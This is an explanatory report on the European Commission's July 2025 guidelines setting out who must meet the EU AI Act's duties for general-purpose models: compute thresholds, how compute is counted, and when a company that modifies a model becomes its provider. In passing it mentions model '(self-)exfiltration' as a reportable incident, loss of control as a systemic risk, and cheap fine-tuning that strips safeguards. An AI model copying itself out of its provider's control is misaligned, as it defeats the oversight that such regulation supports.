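# The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who must follow the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

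## What the guidelines are for and what legal force they have

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who must follow the EU's rules for these models. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the roughly 35-page document on 18 July 2025. It sets out how the Commission interprets Chapter V of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

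Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the Act grades these systems by the risk of their use, from minimal to unacceptable. A model is a component of a system, and someone has to add other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. General-purpose models have their own chapter because many products made by other firms can contain the same model, and those firms need to understand the model to meet their own duties under the Act. Large models that generate text, images or video are typical examples.

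The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Act covers providers in "a third country" as well as those in the Union. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this clause remained after the July 2026 amendments.

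### What providers have to do

Articles 53 and 54 of the Act give every provider of a general-purpose model five duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds some detail.

- Write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing resources and energy that the work consumed. The provider hands it over when the AI Office asks, that being the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. National authorities that want to see it have to go through the AI Office.
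- Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems: what tasks it is meant for, what uses the provider allows, what the model takes in and puts out, how to integrate it, and what kind of data went into it. The provider has to offer this without waiting for a request.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. This includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works.
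- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.
- If the company is outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative in the Union before the model goes on the market.

Providers of open-source models are exempt, under certain conditions, from the two documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

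Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, and releasing such a model as open source does not exempt it. This class covers general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training, as a proxy. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training runs many examples through the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) belongs to the class, and the Commission can also designate models individually.

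The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, which the Commission says include loss of control over the model. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

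The duty to report serious incidents is one example of what the guidelines add to the Act. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems. In the guidelines, the AI Office applies that definition to general-purpose models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and "(self-)exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

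### What the Act leaves open

A company cannot tell whether these duties apply to it unless it knows whether it has a general-purpose model and whether it is the provider of that model, and the Act is unclear on both points.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it gives companies no test they could run. If a mid-sized language model translates well, summarises tolerably and writes poor code, two honest engineers could disagree about whether its range is wide enough or its performance competent, and the rest of the Act would not settle the matter. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest, referring to models with at least a billion parameters "trained with a large amount of data". The AI Office's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation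 of the Commission guidelines* pointed out that the recital does not specify how much data counts as large.

The Commission chose to identify general-purpose models by their training compute, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, combined with the kind of output they can generate. It thought a precise list of tasks unworkable because these models have so many capabilities and uses, and the AI Office called benchmarks "still too immature" for the job. The Commission also wanted an inexpensive check, because many firms will have to run it only to learn that the rules don't apply to them. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

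The Act also doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. Recital 97 says only that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", fine-tuning being further training that adapts an existing model. If every adjustment created a new provider, a small firm that fine-tuned a model on its own customer letters would have to produce documentation and a copyright policy. But if modification never did, a company could rebuild almost all of another company's model without taking on a provider's obligations. The Commission again sets a compute threshold, which for modifications is one third of the compute used to train the original model.

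Besides these two questions, the guidelines cover the conditions for the open-source exemptions and what companies can expect from enforcement. They concern only the AI Act, so a company cannot rely on them under other EU laws, including those on liability.

### How the Commission wrote them

Article 96(1) of the Act obliges the Commission to produce guidelines on how to implement the law. The AI Office held a public consultation on the guidelines for general-purpose AI models from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Its working paper laid out a "preliminary approach" to each question, with a disclaimer that the paper did not prejudge the Commission's final decision. Hundreds of stakeholders gave input, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published with the final text. On 30 June the Commission presented an earlier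 version to the member states through the European Artificial Intelligence Board. It also drew on a pool of experts that its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had set up to advise the AI Office on classifying models.

The consultation changed the substance of the guidelines. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, finds that the Commission's position changed on several points. Three of the changes are easy to see when the two texts are read side by side.

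The compute figure for a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 FLOP in April to 10^23 FLOP in the July guidelines. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the smaller models behind the April figure were poor examples of what the Act should cover, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The figure also carries less weight than first proposed. In April the AI Office proposed to "presume" that a model above it was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. By July the figure had become an "indicative criterion", a rule of thumb that the Commission applies first but that the facts of a case can override. This may make little practical difference, since a company above the figure will want evidence ready either way. But the softer term is arguably more accurate, because the guidelines cannot themselves shift a burden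 of proof.

Under the April paper, a provider's later work on its own model would have counted as a distinct model, with its own documentation, once that work used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission dropped this rule. In the July text, everything the provider does from the start of the large pre-training run onward belongs to the same model, which spares developers who often update their models a good deal of paperwork.

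In April the AI Office expected the guidelines and the Code of Practice to come out in May or June, but both were late. The Code, a voluntary document listing measures by which providers can show that they comply, appeared on 10 July. The guidelines followed on 18 July and the template for the public summary of training content on 24 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The guidelines explain who has duties, the Code explains how to fulfil them, and providers use the template to write the summary. The duties applied from 2 August, so companies had fifteen days to find out for certain how the Commission would read the scope of the law. The Commission could not fine anyone until a year after the duties began.

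### Binding on whom?

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the guidelines set out the interpretation on which the Commission "will base its enforcement action", subject to a case-by-case assessment (paragraph 9).

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so a company cannot turn to a second regulator with a different view. A provider that thinks the Commission has misread Article 3(63) is free to act on its own reading, but it should expect to defend that reading to the AI Office first, and to get an answer from the Court only if the dispute goes that far. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the criteria already (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI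 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The guidelines also do not fully protect companies. Suppose a firm trains a language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the Commission's figure. By the rule of thumb, the firm has no duties. But if the model turns out to be general and competent across many tasks, it still falls under Article 3(63), and the guidelines expressly allow for that exception. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen spoke of "providing legal certainty" in the statement carried by EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That was somewhat generous, because the guidelines give companies only a fairly good forecast of how one enforcer will behave, useful as that is.

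The numbers in the guidelines differ in legal standing. The 10^25 figure for systemic risk is law because it is in Article 51(2) of the Act, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a formal piece of secondary legislation. The 10^23 figure and the one-third rule are not in the Act. The Commission created them and can replace them by amending its guidelines, and the Court could set them aside.

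The guidelines treat both the 10^23 FLOP threshold and the one-third rule as indicative, but the Commission's shorter explanations do not always make this clear. Its notice of 18 July says that a model above 10^23 FLOP with the right kind of output "is considered to be" general-purpose, and does not mention exceptions. The FAQ mentions exceptions to that threshold but presents the one-third rule as fixed.

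The guidelines come close to creating a reporting procedure. In them, the Commission writes that providers who do not adhere to the Code "will have to report" to the AI Office the measures they have taken instead. The European Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, now lists these reports among the documents that providers should submit through its secure platform, alongside notifications and incident reports that the Act itself requires. For the reports, the page cites section 5.1 of the guidelines. A company could dispute whether a non-binding text can require a report, but it would have a harder time arguing that it need not show compliance at all, because the underlying duties come from the Act.

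### Approval, adoption and revision

On 18 July 2025 the Commission approved the guidelines in draft but did not formally adopt them. Its communication of that date, C(2025) 5045, approves "the content of the draft" and attaches the guidelines as an annex. This approval settles the wording and lets the Commission publish the text at once. Formal adoption is a separate step that must wait for translations into the other official languages. The distinction makes little practical difference to a provider, because neither step makes the guidelines binding and the Commission had already announced its interpretation when it approved the draft.

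The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now has all 24 language versions of the text. The communication approving the guidelines is available there only in English. The page lists 18 July 2025 as the publication date and no separate adoption date. The Commission last updated the page on 20 April 2026 and has not posted a revised text there.

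That page is also the safer place to look up passages. In at least one circulating copy of the July text, three sub-points are wrongly numbered as paragraphs, so every paragraph number from 60 onward is three too high and the internal cross-references point to the wrong paragraphs. For example, the review clause is paragraph 113 but is numbered 116 in that copy.

The review clause sets no timetable. The Commission commits to reviewing the guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", taking into account providers' practical experience, enforcement, Court rulings, and changes in technology and the market. It may then amend or withdraw them. In April, the AI Office had said that the compute threshold was likely to change, and that the focus on the large pre-training run was "especially likely" to change.

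The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act a year after the Commission had settled the text of the guidelines, which have not changed so far. The regulation mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. An independent guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the legislators rolled back nothing already in force. That includes the duties of general-purpose model providers, which had by then applied for eleven months.

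## Which models are covered: the compute thresholds and how compute is counted

Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language or images or video from text. Language can be text, including code, or audio, including speech.

The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers were using roughly that much compute in mid-2025 to train a model with one billion parameters, the size named in recital 98, on a large amount of data. The April figure of 10^22 was based on small research models, which the annex leaves out. Seven of the annex's eight examples are at 10^23 or more. A training run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), so a well-funded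 start-up could easily reach the threshold.

The condition on output excludes large specialised models. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than a model with any other kind of output. Image and video generators can usually do less, but the Commission included those that work from text because they can produce flexible content for many different tasks.

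Exceptions run both ways. A model that misses the criterion can still be covered, and one that meets it is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks generality or can only do a narrow set of tasks competently. The guidelines work through a dozen or so cases, including these:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
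| Language model without a wide range of skills | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | No, if it only transcribes well |
| Music generator that takes lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics are speech | No, if it only makes music well |
| Image upscaler | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it only upscales well |
| Chess model | 10^24 | No | No |

The rules cover neither the transcription model nor the chess model. The chess company can establish this by checking what its model produces, but the transcription company must be ready to show that its model is narrow, and the Commission does not say how many tasks would be too many. If the transcription model also translated recordings, summarised them and answered questions about them, the exception would be hard to defend.

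The upscaler takes an image as input rather than text, so it should fail the output condition as worded, but the Commission treats it as passing. This does not change the result for the upscaler, but the developer of a large image-editing model with broader capabilities could not safely rely on the wording.

All the exceptions in the guidelines concern large, narrow models. The guidelines give no example of a small model that is general enough to be covered, a case that will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

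### Two ways to estimate compute

The first method starts from the model's design. For a large language model of the standard dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in every step, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain the six. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much. Their study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025.

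Two models from the annex show how the formula works:

- Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the line.
- Model C has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. 6 × 600 million × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

Model A is more than six times the size of Model C, but Model C was trained on eleven times as much data, which puts it above the compute threshold while Model A falls below. Recital 98 would instead include Model A and leave out Model C. Model A has well over a billion parameters, and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are hard to call a small amount of data, while Model C has fewer than a billion parameters. Since the recital says that models like Model A "should be considered" general, its provider would be unwise to assume the model isn't covered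 just because its training compute was 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Model B, an image generator, used 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 300 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets roughly 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding). At 45%, the total would fall below 10^23. Utilisation in language model training typically lies between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, so the assumed figure can determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it.

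Providers may estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, about as wide as the Commission's margin. They propose requiring providers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean. The Commission has no rule for a provider whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

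### The second line, at 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training does. Providers allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins and to notify it if the estimate meets the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider reached it.

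A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute. Later training by the same provider counts as work on the same model, so a model can reach the threshold after its release.

The two lines also use different counts. For 10^23, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes:

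- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count.
- training any models whose weights it merges into the final one. Ten separately trained models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would put the merged model at 2 × 10^25.

The provider can leave out:

- training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, one
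- training reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and other auxiliary models
- evaluations and red-teaming
- failed experiments and exploratory research that help only through what the staff learned
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public data.

Suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter parent model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company uses it to generate one trillion tokens of private data for a 30-billion-parameter student, which is trained from scratch on ten trillion tokens, including those. Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the data needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^25 threshold, because the compute used to train the parent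 doesn't count. But if the company kept only one sample in twenty, the parent would have to generate 20 trillion tokens to get the same one trillion. That would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a developer can store the data and train other models on it. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act suggests otherwise, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

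### Rebuttal and designation

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider should support it with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It should therefore be easier to rebut the presumption for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 8 × 10^25.

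Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission has to send it a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Safeguards do not count as a rebuttal, whether planned or already in place. Even if a provider plans to block every question about biological weapons, the Commission considers that the underlying model would still pose the risk and that someone would have to keep checking that the block works. The provider can instead count the block towards its duty to mitigate systemic risk.

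The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, and it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months later, and only if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition for notification, and the provider may be fined.

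### Is compute a good enough proxy?

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that the Act defines AI systems in technologically neutral terms but departs from that neutrality by adopting one-dimensional compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable metric available because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The Joint Research Centre's compute study, which Heim co-wrote, acknowledges that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because newer models improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, which a count of training compute leaves out.

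*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study in the same collection, provides the evidence that raises the most doubt about the thresholds. It proposes testing models directly on four kinds of ability: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The tests use more than 16,000 benchmark questions, each rated for how much it demands of each ability. A model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

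Among the 15 models reported, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averages 4.13. Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so it is presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk. By the simple formula, the smaller model would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Some of its lead probably comes from reasoning at length before it answers. Even so, a regulator looking only at compute would rank Llama above the smaller model, which is the wrong order on these tests.

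The Commission can cover a strong distilled model with a low compute count only by designating it. Counting the parent model's training compute would not obviously work better because, as Erben and colleagues point out about auxiliary models generally, nobody knows how to work out what share of one model's training compute contributed to another's capability.

Testing also has problems. Burden and colleagues found that which models qualify as general-purpose depends heavily on the pass mark, but hardly at all on how the scores are averaged. They suggest that a mark of around 4.0 matches people's intuitive sense of "general-purpose", and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own results, so it would narrowly fail a mark of 4.0, as would Llama 3.1 405B. I think a rule that excludes GPT-4o would be hard to defend legally.

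To assess systemic risk, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's benchmark results into one score. It sets each benchmark's weight by applying principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main dimension along which models differ, to the results of more than 30 models. The worked example uses four benchmarks, with weights of 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for coding (HumanEval). A model's score is the sum of its four results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplied by its weight, minus 5.25.

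A model that gets 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on these tests scores about 1.37. The bar is the score of a reference model that the regulator picks. The study uses GPT-4o as its example, which scores 0.99. To save money, a provider would start with MMLU-Pro alone and stop if its model got less than 65%. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks and the bar updated every six months. They already thought HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, might be too easy to separate the best models.

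That short shelf life is a fair reason to keep using compute for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as a temporary measure but asks for a capabilities-based alternative. The Commission says only that it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

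### Checking the figures

Providers calculate their own compute, and a company whose model is just under 10^25 FLOP has good reason to report a low number. The Commission relies on documentation, its power to request information, and the threat of a fine. Erben and colleagues suggest further checks, such as asking cloud companies for usage records, investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. They acknowledge that comparing a provider's figures with one another would not expose false figures that are consistent. Cloud records would be better evidence, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act gives the regulator access to those records.

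### A fixed line and a growing number of models

The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Its list ends around mid-2025. When developers publish too little information, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

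Figures for 2026 are rough forecasts. Erben and colleagues projected 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, a range too wide to plan with. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

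Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and the figure for Claude is speculative. The argument against raising the threshold is that algorithms keep improving, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify the leading models or every model above some level of danger. The Act's definition refers to "the most advanced models", which favours raising it.

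Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026.

For now, providers of models that a higher threshold would exclude have to use the rebuttal procedure to seek release from the extra duties. The Commission reads "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 could have a good case for release today. But each provider has to make its case separately, and the Commission has to assess it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

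## Who counts as the provider: developers, companies that modify a model, and open-source releases

Most companies can tell at once whether they are the provider of a model. A company that commissions a model and releases it counts just as much as one that develops its own. The European Commission gives two less obvious examples in its guidelines:

- If a developer uploads a model to an online repository that someone else runs, the developer is the provider, not the repository.
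- If a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator. It can also be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

Almost any way of letting others use a model counts as placing it on the market. This includes offering it as a download, through a cloud service or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It also includes installing the model on a customer's servers or building it into a chatbot or phone app.

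### Harder cases: internal use and models from outside the EU

A company can be a provider without releasing its model. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it only internally to assess loan applications would be a provider.

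The guidelines are harder to apply to an AI company that keeps its strongest model in-house. If the model only helps researchers run experiments, the company can argue that no product depends on it. A model that writes much of the code for the company's products may well be essential to them, but the Commission does not explain what "essential" means.

Often one company develops the model and another builds and sells a product that uses it. The model's developer has the duties for the model, and the company selling the product has whatever duties the Act attaches to the AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. If a firm builds an agent on someone else's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

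A developer can be the provider even if it first supplies the model outside the EU. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in Spain. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the chatbot is. The Canadian developer is the provider, even if it has never done business in Europe, unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that contain the model.

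If the developer has excluded the EU, the Brazilian company becomes the provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train and summarise data it may never have seen. The Commission does not explain how, so the company should get the information from the developer before selling anything in Spain.

The Commission's guidelines give no example of a company that puts its own name on someone else's unmodified model. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that such a company should count as the provider, because the Act already treats companies that rebrand high-risk systems this way. On their reading, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider if it named its in-house assistant "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it named it "UnicornGPT". This seems to go too far, because the Act's definition requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed.

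### When a modification creates a new provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Some modifiers cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it. For them, the threshold for counting as a provider is a third of 10^23 FLOP if the original is an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 FLOP if it is a model with systemic risk.

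Readers can easily mistake these fallbacks for the main rule, partly because the April draft worked differently. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives the draft's trigger as a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold the AI Office was then proposing. Orrick describes the April rule as a third of the original model's compute, but that became the rule only in July. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the final version correctly.

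The Commission made the rule relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP for a 1-billion-parameter model and 2.4 × 10^22 for a 400-billion-parameter one. Under the fixed April figure, a company would have become a provider after fine-tuning the larger model on about 1.3 billion tokens or the smaller one on 500 billion.

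By the formula for dense language models, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, takes 6 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a company exceeds the one-third threshold only if it fine-tunes the model on more than 5 trillion tokens. This is a third of the original 15 trillion because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations. A company that fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens uses less than 0.01% of the original compute.

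The fallback would set the threshold at about 0.7 trillion tokens instead, but it doesn't apply here because anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the compute. It matters mainly for models whose developers publish neither. For any ordinary model above 10^23 FLOP, the fallback is stricter than the main rule, so a modifier has good reason to look for the original model's actual training compute.

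Companies can also fine-tune a model through the developer's API. The customer sends training examples, and the developer typically runs the training and keeps the modified weights, the numbers that make up most of a model's parameters. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the developer is the modifier, in which case the change is part of the developer's own model. A company that downloads the weights and trains the model on its own machines is clearly the modifier.

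### What a new provider has to do

If the original model is not classified as posing systemic risk, a company that becomes a provider by modifying it has duties only for the modification. The company must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the change. A company outside the EU also needs an authorised representative.

If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluations and incident reports. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

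Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes a provider by substantially modifying a model should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The company could then be liable if its modification makes the product defective and the defect injures someone.

### A gap around 10^25 FLOP

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap near the systemic-risk threshold, though this is an inference from the rules, not one of the Commission's examples. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company used only 22% as much compute as the developer, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider, and the developer's own model is still below the threshold. Neither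 company would have to notify the Commission, although the developer would have had to if it had done the extra training itself.

According to Hacker and Holweg, the April draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its work first took the combined compute of the original model and the modification past 10^25 floating-point operations. They supported this test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting a model's development between them. The July guidelines do not include this test.

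The Commission could still act. It could argue that the extra training significantly changed the model's capabilities, which would make the second company a provider however much compute it used. It could also designate the model, or rely on Article 51(2), which refers to a model's cumulative compute and does not specify who must have supplied it. But a company that relied on the one-third rule would have had little warning.

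### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that compute measures how much training a company did, not what the training did to the model. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, can take little compute. Hacker and Holweg point to research in which fine-tuning on very little data significantly and unexpectedly changed a model's behaviour. They also describe an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. Under the one-third rule, that organisation would normally have no duties as a model provider.

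The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It expects more companies to become providers as they use more compute for modifications. It sees no need for every modification to create a new provider, noting that under EU product rules only important changes can turn an existing product into a new one. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in April that no modification then in use would reach the systemic-risk figure.

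There is some evidence that modifications could become large enough to make the modifying company a provider. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the pre-training run may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. An outside company that did this much further training would use two thirds as much compute as the original run, well over the guidelines' one-third threshold.

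The Commission's approach handles worries about paperwork better than it handles safety. It spares nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model from a provider's obligations, but it leaves the original provider to deal with small modifications. The Commission says this provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If anyone can download the model, the provider's risk assessment should then consider what happens when someone removes the safeguards. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to make such an assessment.

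### Other ways to draw the line

A more direct test would compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this.

One way to measure how much a modification changes a model is to compare capability profiles, using the four ability scores that Burden and colleagues proposed for identifying general-purpose models. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. If a model scores 3.5 on all four abilities and a modified version scores 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 and 4.2, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum to the largest single difference because, when several modifications push a model in the same direction, their separate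 distances add up to the total distance.

The other is to compare the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and correct for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and a κ of 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both models get 80% of a four-option test right. Independent models would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final answer.

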